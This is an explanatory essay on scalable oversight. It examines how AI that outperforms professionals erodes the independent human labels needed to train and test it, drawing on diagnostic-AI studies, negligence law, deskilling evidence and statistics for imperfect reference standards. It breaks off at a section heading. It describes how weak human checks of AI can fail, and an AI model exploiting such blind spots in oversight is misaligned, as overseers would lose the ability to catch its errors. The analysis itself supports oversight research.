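# Losing human ground truth in the professions as a small case of the scalable oversight problem

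## Human judgment as the standard for training and testing AI

Companies that build AI for medicine, law and similar fields usually rely on professionals to supply the right answers. Radiologists mark X-rays as showing cancer or not, and lawyers mark documents as relevant to a lawsuit or not. Developers train their systems on those marks, then use another set to measure how often the systems make mistakes. This assumes that the professional knows better than the machine, or at least knows enough to catch its mistakes. For some tasks that assumption no longer holds. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, have worked on the general problem since 2016 under the name scalable oversight.

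### From an X-ray to a test score

A radiologist reads a chest X-ray that shows a faint shadow near the top of the right lung and writes "cancer". When a developer attaches that word to the image, it becomes a label, which is the answer paired with a case and used to train a model or score its performance.

Suppose the developer uses the film for training, and the half-trained model gives it a 30% probability of cancer. A common training rule assigns a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the labelled answer, so the penalty here is −ln(0.3), or about 1.2. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, so that a similar shadow might get 31% the next time. After many thousands of films, the model's outputs come to resemble the radiologists' labels. If the radiologist had written "no cancer", the same rule would have pushed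 the probability down even if the patient had cancer, because the program has access only to the label.

The developer may instead keep the film back for testing. The finished model gives it 70%, which is above the chosen threshold, so the model's answer is "cancer". This matches the label, so the film is tallied as a true positive. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI, works through such a tally for 1,000 people screened for a heart disorder. The test caught 160 of the 200 people who had the disorder and missed 40. Of the 800 others, it cleared 700 and wrongly flagged 100. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is therefore 160/200, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of unaffected people it clears, is 700/800, or 87.5%. Of the 260 people it flagged, only 160, about 62%, had the disorder.

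Calculating all of these figures requires knowing which 200 people are ill. Ground truth is the usual name for the labels that developers treat as correct, even when those labels are wrong. If the radiologist missed a tumour and wrote "no cancer", a model's correct detection of that tumour counts as a false positive.

In a test of accuracy, the reference standard is the procedure that produces the ground truth. The cheapest is a single professional's reading, but anything that person misses will also be missing from the ground truth. A panel is usually more accurate. For example, three radiologists may read the same film separately, then settle the label by majority vote or discussion. This removes many individual errors, but all three may miss a tumour behind the heart, and then their consensus is wrong too.

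An outcome label comes from evidence other than the reading of the film, such as a biopsy that finds cancer cells or a cancer diagnosis within the next two years. These labels arrive late, and most people whose films look clear have no biopsy result because doctors have no reason to do one. Some professional questions have no equivalent test. Lawyers have to judge whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit, and a panel of more experienced lawyers may be the best reference standard available.

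### Why the check has to be independent

A professional checking an AI needs both accuracy and independent judgment, which means forming an answer without seeing the AI's. Without that independence, even accurate labels can be useless as a check.

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 films and gets 50 wrong, and a radiologist who reads the same films alone gets 100 wrong. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she will be right on about 45 of the 50 films the AI misread, and those 45 errors will show up as disagreements. Someone still has to separate them from about 95 other disagreements in which she is the one mistaken. A colleague of hers looks at the AI's answer first and adopts it every time. His labels are more accurate than hers, with 50 errors instead of 100, but they expose none of the AI's mistakes, and a developer who scored the AI against them would report 100% accuracy.

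Few people copy every answer an AI gives them, but seeing an answer still influences them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, name two biases behind this. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In one of their experiments, people without expertise in the subject read long answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then researched the questions online. They ended up more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The result may not fully apply to radiologists, who know far more about their subject than these participants did. But it suggests that telling people to check an answer they have already seen is a weak remedy for these biases.

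### Scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei and colleagues were largely concerned with how to train a system towards a goal when checking its work often is too expensive. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on ability, describing scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. They also tried out an experimental design for studying the problem, called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts check the result. The term now covers proposed methods as well as the problem. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) describe the aim as enabling "weaker but trustworthy" overseers to supervise stronger systems. The overseers can be people, smaller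 AI models or groups of imperfect evaluators.

Recchia and colleagues describe a potential "dependency trap". People most want help from AI where expert judgment is unreliable or hard to find, but they need sound expert judgment to be confident that the AI stays reliable there.

Suppose a hospital's AI reads films better than its radiologists do. The radiologists then have good reasons to follow it, including the fear of a negligence suit if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong. Overruling it also tends to reduce accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found, in Recchia and colleagues' summary, that where the AI was better than the people, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone. But the radiologists' readings also provide the labels for the AI's next version and its next test. If they see the AI's answer first and mostly accept it, their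 labels largely repeat its output. If they read without it, the labels are independent but come from the weaker reader, and a disagreement no longer shows which of the two is wrong. The hospital needs a way for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system, which researchers on scalable oversight are trying to find for advanced AI in general.

### Whether AI already outperforms physicians

This is already a problem in diagnosis from case records, where AI has moved ahead of at least some professionals. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) and announced it the same day in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO named the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case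 Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Most earlier medical AI took in a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans all at once. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO works in steps. It asks about the patient's history, chooses tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results come in. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The physician or AI being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests, or give a single, final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the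 requests and reveals findings only when asked. If a requested finding isn't in the published case, the model makes up a result consistent with the rest, because replying "not available" would hint that the request was not relevant to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of these replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and judged that none gave away the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO is a single language model playing a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the output for consistency. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. The panel raised the possibility of a toxin in the first round, asked about sanitizer, and confirmed the answer with a targeted test, for a total of $795. Without the panel, the same model focused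 on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

The reference standard was the final diagnosis printed in the journal. In the 2025 version, another language model marked the answers on a five-point scale. A 4 meant that the patient's treatment would remain largely unchanged, and any score of 4 or above counted as correct. To check the model's marking, Microsoft's physicians marked 112 of the answers themselves. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. Physicians can manage this kind of check even on cases most of them cannot solve, because the correct diagnosis has been published.

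The printed diagnoses did not come from the physicians taking the test. If the researchers had used those physicians' answers as ground truth, the physicians would have scored perfectly by definition, and any better diagnosis from the AI would have counted as an error.

The simulated cases differ from everyday practice because the journal selects them for difficulty and teaching value, and none of the 304 patients is healthy. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure false positives without healthy patients, and a system that found something rare in everyone would do well on these cases. The emergency cases in the 2026 study are closer to everyday practice, and the gap there is narrower but still large.

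The AI was also compared with weaker doctors than a very ill patient would eventually see. In the 2025 version they were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists, who might in practice refer a puzzling patient to a specialist. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) noted that the published study also did not include specialists working together on the hard cases. Nori and colleagues asked whether the fair comparison is with one physician or a whole hospital team, but did not settle the question. The simulations also could not show whether patients would get better treatment or live longer.

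In Microsoft's cases, a physician has already decided which facts belong in the opening summary, and the simulated patient answers in clean clinical language. Real patients forget things and bring up complaints that turn out to be unrelated. The physician Robert Wachter (2026) predicts in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* that AI will ultimately be able to turn a messy real case into an accurate statement of the problem, a task that many physicians until recently assumed would stay human. Microsoft's cases do not test that prediction.

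In an April 2026 study, also in *Science*, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model under conditions closer to clinical practice. Some of the diagnostic tasks were based on real emergency department patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one case in which the model used medical records to correctly identify a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as the likely cause of a patient's symptoms. Across the experiments, the model matched and often outperformed the doctors. These were also past cases, so the study does not show how well such a model would do with a patient in the room. But the two results together make it hard to attribute the advantage to Microsoft's simulation alone. Working from a case record, current AI can name the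 right diagnosis more often than an individual generalist does. Neither study shows the same for teams of specialists.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess next. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with the system directly and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Microsoft has given no start date. The comparison depends on physicians who still form their own opinion before they see the system's.

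## How liability, caseload and lost skill remove independent human judgment

A research protocol can require physicians to reach their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, but an ordinary hospital has legal and financial reasons to skip that step. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes where those reasons might lead if an AI made significantly fewer diagnostic errors than the physicians in some specialty. Negligence law would push hospitals to use the AI, and cost pressure would lead them to employ fewer physicians to check it. Eventually, too few people would remain who could label the data for its successor.

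### How negligence law can require a new technology

Negligence law requires physicians to meet a standard of care, which is the skill and caution of a reasonably competent colleague in the same field. A physician who falls below it and injures a patient as a result is liable. The standard can be judged by what most physicians do. Under that approach, physicians are not liable merely for working without a new tool that their profession has not adopted.

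American courts rejected this defence for other trades long ago. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court considered a tugboat that had sailed in 1928 without a working radio, and so without storm warnings. Carrying a radio was not yet the general custom, but Judge Learned Hand found negligence anyway, because radios were cheap and a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose an AI reading costs $5 and prevents one missed cancer per 1,000 patients, and each missed cancer causes $200,000 of harm. PL is then $200 per patient, 40 times the cost of the reading.

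Physicians kept the older defence of following their profession's custom for longer. They could often point to the custom in similar communities, so a rural doctor did not have to match a city hospital. Froomkin and colleagues show that both protections have weakened. By 2009 almost half of the US states had replaced the custom test with one of reasonable care.

*Helling v. Carey* (1974) was an early sign of the change. A patient under 40 had lost vision to glaucoma. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test people that young, but the Supreme Court of Washington held that the doctors should have tested this patient because the test cost so little. Many people criticized the decision and no other court followed it directly, so X-rays and defibrillators are better evidence of how fast the standard of care can change. Courts began to require X-rays for suspected fractures very soon after the technology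 appeared. Automated defibrillators became the standard for first responders in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use.

The law can also adopt a technology too early. Initial studies of electronic fetal monitoring suggested that it would halve both deaths during labour and some kinds of brain damage. Later studies undermined those predictions, but juries went on finding doctors negligent. Hospitals could likewise face legal pressure to keep using a diagnostic AI system after the evidence for it had weakened.

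AI is also easier to adopt than most medical inventions. A new surgical technique requires training, and a new implant may have side effects that take years to appear. An AI that reads scans can run on a computer anywhere, so the hospital only has to send it the image. Froomkin and colleagues expect such systems to be expensive to build but cheap to use for each additional patient, though they call this informed speculation. They compare them to MRI scanners, which at first cost about $3 million each, including installation. Many patients share each scanner, so the cost per patient is low enough that failing to use one is often malpractice.

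Once an AI is the standard of care, a physician who follows it meets the standard, and one who overrules it takes what Froomkin and colleagues call "a terrible malpractice risk". A physician who accepts an absurd diagnosis that any competent colleague would have spotted is still negligent. The law should also normally require both a physician and an AI as long as the two together are demonstrably more accurate than the AI alone. But that requirement protects the physician's role only until the AI does as well by itself. This may happen early, since the review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with a more accurate AI typically produced worse results than the AI alone.

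### Whether better accuracy is enough to create a duty

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) disputes that better accuracy alone creates a legal duty to use an AI under English law. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz argues that a duty to use an AI arises only if regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge its output. They need to know before using it where its training data came from and where it performs badly, and when it makes a recommendation, they need to be able to understand the reasons in clinical terms.

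Berz's main reason is that a court has to judge what one doctor did for one patient. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this one, and it may do badly on patients who were rare in its training data. If the doctor cannot tell whether her patient is one of them, it is hard to call her unreasonable for relying on her own judgment. Berz also doubts that AI is as easy to adopt as Froomkin and colleagues suppose. The National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for deploying it, 20 of them legally necessary.

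Berz seems to be right about the present. The question was still open in American surgery in June 2026. That month, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, asked whether a surgeon would be negligent for ignoring "a potentially superior recommendation" and gave no settled answer.

But Berz's position protects independent judgment less than it first appears to. Once NICE has endorsed a sufficiently transparent system, Berz expects doctors to use it by default and to explain themselves if they don't. "Mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction" would not be enough. If use of the system then becomes customary, the *Bolam* test itself will favour doctors who follow it. Berz's conditions would delay the legal pressure and could keep poorly tested systems out, but once a system met them,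 doctors would face much the same incentives as in the American argument.

Transparency does not make the doctor's judgment independent either. A doctor who studies the AI's explanation and records why she agrees with it gives the accountable judgment Berz wants. But she has seen the AI's answer first, so her agreement is weak evidence that the AI was right. Berz's article excludes generative AI, so it leaves open how these rules would apply to a system like MAI-DxO, which works through a case in conversation.

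Changing the law might not be enough. Froomkin and colleagues point out that if AI is cheap, economic pressure could lead to a very similar result even if the courts played no part.

### From a reviewing physician to a basic check

AI is likely to raise a hospital's costs at first, because the hospital pays for the system and keeps the same number of physicians to check its output. The hospital saves money only when it needs fewer physician hours, so each remaining physician has to review more cases.

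Suppose a radiologist used to read 60 films in five hours, spending five minutes on each. The hospital now gives her 300 films that an AI has already read, which leaves her one minute for each. If the AI is wrong on 5% of them, she has 15 errors to find. A minute is enough to catch an error as obvious as the one IBM's Watson made on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, when it took Toronto for a US city, but it may not be enough to catch a missed faint shadow behind the heart. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that a physician with such a caseload would often detect subtle errors, and think that review could shrink to a "basic reality check". They give no measurements of how fast accuracy falls as the caseload rises, so it is unclear what caseload would cause this.

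The hospital could instead have the AI refer only its low-confidence cases to the radiologist. She would then have more time for each, but she would never see the errors the AI made with high confidence. Froomkin and colleagues mention this option and its flaw in a footnote. I would not count the time saved as a benefit unless someone also checks a sample of the high-confidence cases.

Her liability stays the same. Froomkin and colleagues call her a "crumple zone", Madeline Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. They expect that physicians will eventually refuse the role, insurance premiums will offset much of the savings, or the AI will become so reliable that hospitals and insurers remove the reviewer. Until then, the radiologist has one minute per film and a legal incentive to agree. The hospital will record that she confirmed 300 diagnoses, but she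 will have formed her own opinion on few of them.

### Demand for radiologists since Hinton's warning

Froomkin and colleagues expect that if hospitals needed fewer physicians in a specialty, students would avoid it and hiring committees would spend their money elsewhere. Existing knowledge would survive in databases and among a few specialists, but people would add little to it.

Radiology is their main example. In 2017 *The New Yorker* quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that "they should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years.

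The early evidence on whether students took the advice is mixed. In a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools, fear of displacement by AI discouraged many students from considering radiology. But in the 2017–2018 US residency match, which assigns new doctors to specialist training, the percentage of applicants to diagnostic radiology programs was the highest since 2010. Froomkin and colleagues also quote a patient whose son applied for a course in radiology technology, which the university then cancelled because there were too few jobs. This example is a single course that trained technicians rather than physicians.

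American medical students did not abandon radiology in the first year or so after the warning, which is evidence that predictions alone would not empty the specialty. It is not evidence about what happens after hospitals accept an AI as better than their radiologists, and the figures are from 2018, so they don't cover later changes in demand.

Even a current count of radiologists would answer only part of the question. Some radiologists also carry out or oversee treatment, so a hospital could employ more radiologists than ever while none read a film before seeing the AI's answer. A small group that regularly read films without AI could be a more useful check, if they were still good at it.

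### Evidence on lost skill

The most direct evidence on whether doctors stay good at unaided work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

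*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) reported on four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, a random schedule determined which days the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

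Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In an earlier analysis of 20 randomized trials, using AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points.

This was not a randomized comparison, because the random schedule began only after the "before" period had ended. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. More of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate. The reasons for the examinations also differed somewhat. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the centres introduced AI, but some other change there could have contributed.

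The study also does not show that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found advanced adenomas at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), and cancers in six patients before and eight after. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days when the AI was off. Either lost skill or reduced attention would make them a poorer independent check.

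A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), did not find the same effect. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

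| Study and doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced doctors, at least one adenoma | 28.4% | Not part of the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced doctors, at least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced doctors, at least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

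The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI's help. Their unadjusted rate was higher after the AI was removed than at the start, but the difference almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the result for this group is fairly uncertain.

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding Polish estimate was 0.69. The Norwegian result is therefore hard to reconcile with a loss that large, although the two studies counted different things. A smaller loss remains possible. The AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

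A commentary titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also cites as reassuring a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Together, the three studies do not establish that AI generally erodes doctors' skill, though the Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring it. In all three, the doctors either kept doing some examinations without AI or went back to doing them. Froomkin and colleagues are more concerned about a later generation of doctors who get little or no practice in unaided diagnosis, and we cannot infer from these studies how well those doctors would perform.

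### A new scanner and too few people to label its images

Froomkin and colleagues call their account of what happens next "the most speculative" part of the article. In their first scenario, AI has taken over diagnosis in a specialty while human doctors still choose the treatment; in the second, AI chooses the treatment too. The system in the first scenario works well on the equipment it was trained for, but then a manufacturer introduces a scanner with sharper images.

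A radiologist who could recognize tumours on the old images would probably recognize them on the new ones, and might notice details that were invisible before. According to Froomkin and colleagues, the AI cannot do this, and a sharper image is "a completely new thing" to it. Developers would need a large new set of labelled images, but the specialists who could have labelled them have retired or moved to other work. The same problem arises if doctors want the system to find smaller, earlier-stage tumours, or if medical understanding of a disease changes and the old labels are no longer accurate.

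Sometimes the old AI can label data for the new one. Suppose a clinic replaces the camera it uses to photograph suspicious moles with a sharper one. It could photograph each mole with both cameras, give the old system the old camera's picture, and attach that system's diagnosis to the new camera's picture. With enough pairs, developers could train a new system on the sharper pictures without asking a dermatologist to label them.

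This requires many patients to go through both procedures. A second photograph is harmless and a second MRI scan is merely expensive, but a second X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. The patients who agree to both must also be representative of the people the system will diagnose. Froomkin and colleagues therefore conclude that the shortcut is not available in radiology.

That conclusion seems too strong for a scanner that only produces sharper images. Software could reduce each new image to the old resolution, the old AI could label the reduced copy, and developers could attach the label to the original, without a second scan. This would not work if the new scanner measured something the old one never recorded. A more basic limit of both methods is that the new AI learns to reproduce the old one's labels. If a tumour is visible only in the sharper image, the old AI will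 label the case "no cancer" and the new one will learn to ignore the tumour. Finding out what the new detail means requires outcome labels or a person who can interpret it.

How serious the shortage becomes depends partly on how many labels developers need. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that a system that learns from fewer examples would take up less of doctors' time. Training on unlabelled images can also reduce the number of labels needed, though developers still need some to specify what the system should look for. If a few hundred were enough, a handful of specialists could supply them. Developers would also need reliable labels to test whether the new system was at least as good as the old one.

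Froomkin and colleagues worry that if an AI is retrained on the results of its own decisions, nobody could be confident that its diagnoses were still good, and it might stop improving. They do not claim that it must get worse, and they say so in discussing the second scenario, where the risk is greater.

Equitable Growth (2018), an economics research organization in Washington, posted an objection to a draft of the article. It argued that doctors must stay in the loop because diagnoses assign patients to categories that people have defined, and doctors later assess whether a diagnosis was correct. It saw a potential problem only much further in the future, when an AI recommends treatments because similar patients did better on them but cannot explain why.

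The objection is strongest where doctors have good evidence to check a diagnosis against, as Microsoft's physicians did. For example, a surgeon who operates on a supposed tumour and finds none has discovered an error without being better than the AI at reading scans.

But doctors can define a category without being able to recognize examples of it. A committee could agree on exactly what counts as a lung tumour even if no one on it could find a small one on a new kind of scan. Froomkin and colleagues note that later assessment is also uneven. An operation may reveal a false alarm within weeks, while a missed tumour can take years to be discovered, and some patients die of something else first. When a missed tumour is discovered, someone still has to judge whether it was visible on the original scan, which takes the same scan-reading skill that the specialty would have stopped teaching.

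## What human labels can and cannot show about a system that outperforms humans

Even if enough radiologists remain to label the test films without seeing the AI's answers, the AI still loses points whenever it is right about a film they mislabeled. How many points it loses depends on how accurate the radiologists are, how common the disease is, and whether the AI tends to be wrong about the same patients as they are.

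### A perfect AI scored against an imperfect reader

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. One radiologist reads all the films and supplies the ground truth labels. Her sensitivity is 80% and her specificity is 95%, so she labels 80 of the 100 ill patients and 45 of the 900 healthy ones "ill". The ground truth contains 125 "ill" labels, and 45 of them are wrong.

Suppose one radiologist's readings serve as the labels for a group in which 100 patients are ill. She labels 125 patients "ill", of whom 80 are ill and 45 are healthy. A perfect AI flags the 100 patients who are really ill and matches 80 of her 125 labels, so its measured sensitivity is 64%. A second radiologist with the same skill, whose errors are independent of hers, flags 64 of the 80 ill patients she caught and about 2 of the 45 healthy patients she wrongly flagged, so he scores 66/125, or 53%. An AI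 that copies her answers, including her mistakes, scores 100%.

| Scored against the first radiologist's labels | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI | 100% | 100% | 64% | 98% |
| Second radiologist, independent errors | 80% | 95% | 53% | 93% |
| AI that copies the first radiologist | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives the general formula. Written with prevalence instead of patient counts, it is:

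measured sensitivity = [P × Se_R × Se + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp_R) × (1 − Sp)] / [P × Se_R + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp_R)]

Here P is the prevalence, Se_R and Sp_R are the sensitivity and specificity of the reference standard, and Se and Sp are the test's true sensitivity and specificity. The denominator is the share of patients whom the reference standard labels ill. The numerator is the share whom both the reference standard and the test label ill, rightly or wrongly. The formula assumes conditional independence, meaning that among ill patients, and separately among healthy patients, the reference standard's result does not help predict the test's result.

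For a perfect test, the formula reduces to the share of the reader's "ill" labels that are correct, which falls quickly as the disease gets rarer. With the same radiologist, a perfect AI would score 94% at a prevalence of 50% but only 14% at a prevalence of 1%, because at 1% she would wrongly flag about 50 healthy patients for every 8 ill ones she correctly flagged.

A developer who sees only the 64% cannot tell what it means. According to FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for companies that submit devices to the US regulator, a new test may agree poorly with an imperfect comparison because it is either better or worse, and there is "no statistical solution" for deciding which. Where no accepted reference standard exists, FDA asks companies to report "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity, a term for the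 same calculation that doesn't imply the comparison was correct.

### Ranking systems without measuring them

When errors are independent, imperfect labels can still rank systems correctly. Youden's index combines sensitivity and specificity by adding them and subtracting 1, so it is 0 for a test no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The formula above and its counterpart for specificity imply that imperfect labels multiply every system's index by the same factor, as long as the systems read the same patients.

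In the example that factor is about 0.62. The perfect AI's index shrinks from 1 to 0.62, and the second radiologist's from 0.75 to 0.46. The developer can correctly conclude that the AI is better than the second radiologist. But the factor depends on the first radiologist's accuracy. Without knowing that accuracy, the developer cannot tell whether an AI with a measured index of 0.62 is a perfect one scored against a mediocre reader's labels or a mediocre one scored against an excellent reader's.

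Sensitivity alone can rank a worse AI above a better one. An AI that catches 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones would have a sensitivity of 65% when measured against these labels, one percentage point higher than the perfect AI, because some of its false alarms match the radiologist's.

Using more readers can improve the labels. Suppose three radiologists with the same skill and independent errors each read every film, and the majority decides. The majority catches an ill patient 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2) and wrongly flags a healthy one only 0.7% of the time. The panel labels about 90 ill patients and 7 healthy ones as ill, and the perfect AI's measured sensitivity rises from 64% to about 93%. If all three radiologists make the same mistakes, the measured sensitivity stays at 64%.

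### How a trained AI comes to share its labellers' mistakes

Independence is hard to defend for an AI that learned from the labels of similar radiologists. Suppose radiologists label a certain kind of shadow "cancer" 70% of the time. The training penalty, −ln(p), is lowest on average when the model's probability matches that share, so a well-trained model gives such films a cancer probability of about 70%. With a threshold of 50%, it calls all of them cancer. If they are cancer, the model has outperformed its labellers by averaging out their occasional mistakes.

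If only 30% of radiologists recognize a certain kind of tumour, the model learns to give it a probability of 30% and, at the same threshold, misses every case. An AI can therefore learn from radiologists, become more accurate than any of them, and still be wrong where most of them are wrong. A test scored against a new panel of radiologists will count many of those errors as correct answers.

Even a partial overlap in errors can change the ranking. Suppose an AI has the same true accuracy as the two radiologists but shares some of the first one's errors. It flags 70 of the 80 ill patients she caught and 10 of the 20 she missed. Among the healthy patients, it flags 5 of the 45 she wrongly flagged and 40 of the other 855. It matches 75 of her 125 "ill" labels and scores 60%, against 53% for the second radiologist. The developer would wrongly conclude that the AI was better than the second radiologist.

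*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* has a similar constructed example, in which the reference standard never flags a healthy patient. A test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 80% when its errors are independent of the reference standard's, but 96% when the two tests have a correlation of 0.4 among ill patients.

Some studies include the system's own answers in the ground truth used to judge it. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticized a study of the same name by Ndiaye and colleagues, which compared commercial AI software with radiologists on 50 dog and cat cases. That study used the readers' majority opinion as the ground truth and counted the AI's answer as one vote. Because fewer than six radiologists read each case on average, the AI's vote could sometimes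 decide which answer counted as correct.

### Correcting for the reader's errors

Statisticians have developed several methods for testing without a gold standard, meaning a reference standard that makes no errors. The simplest applies if the reader's sensitivity and specificity are already known. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested a correction by Staquet and colleagues, which can be written as:

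corrected sensitivity = (Sp_R × F − B) / (L − (1 − Sp_R) × N)

F is the number of patients the AI flagged, B is the number of flagged patients the reader called healthy, L is the number of "ill" labels, and N is the total number of patients. For the perfect AI, the correction gives (0.95 × 100 − 20) / (125 − 0.05 × 1,000) = 75/75, or 100%, which is the true value.

The correction also assumes conditional independence. For the AI that copies the radiologist, it gives a sensitivity of 158%, so the developer can tell that something is wrong. The error is harder to notice for the AI that shares only some of her errors, because its corrected sensitivity is a believable 92% when its true sensitivity is 80%. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the correction worked well when errors were independent and poorly when they were correlated. When prevalence was below 10% or above 90%, it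 could produce impossible values even with independent errors.

Correcting for a human reader's errors requires an estimate of the reader's accuracy. Sherwin works through a study in which a test has a measured sensitivity of 76%. The corrected sensitivity is 91% if the reference standard has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, but 85% if the standard has 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Finding out which pair is right requires an earlier study with a better reference standard, and for some professional questions no better standard exists.

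### Rechecking only the disagreements

Another approach, called discrepancy analysis, is to run a better test on the cases where the AI and the reader disagree, then correct the labels using the results. It is tempting because disagreements are few and the AI or the reader must be wrong in each.

The FDA gives an example of 220 patients in which correcting only the disputed labels makes a new test look more sensitive than it is. The new test and an older one agree on 211 patients, and checking the other nine against a reference standard shows that the new test was right on eight. If the developer corrects only those labels, the new test appears to have found 45 of 46 ill patients, a sensitivity of 98%. In fact, 51 patients were ill and it found 44 of them, or 86%. Both tests had missed the same six patients, and nobody rechecked them because the tests agreed.

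The correction can only move cases from disagreement to agreement. The FDA notes that replacing the better test with a coin flip would still make the new test look more accurate. An AI that has learned its labellers' mistakes is especially likely to benefit, because more of its errors match the labels.

The remedy is to also recheck a random sample of the agreements against a real reference standard, and to weight the results by how many cases each sample represents. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found several such modifications in the literature but thought it still unclear whether they remove enough of the bias. A hospital would have to order further tests for some patients whom both the radiologist and the AI had cleared.

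### Latent class models
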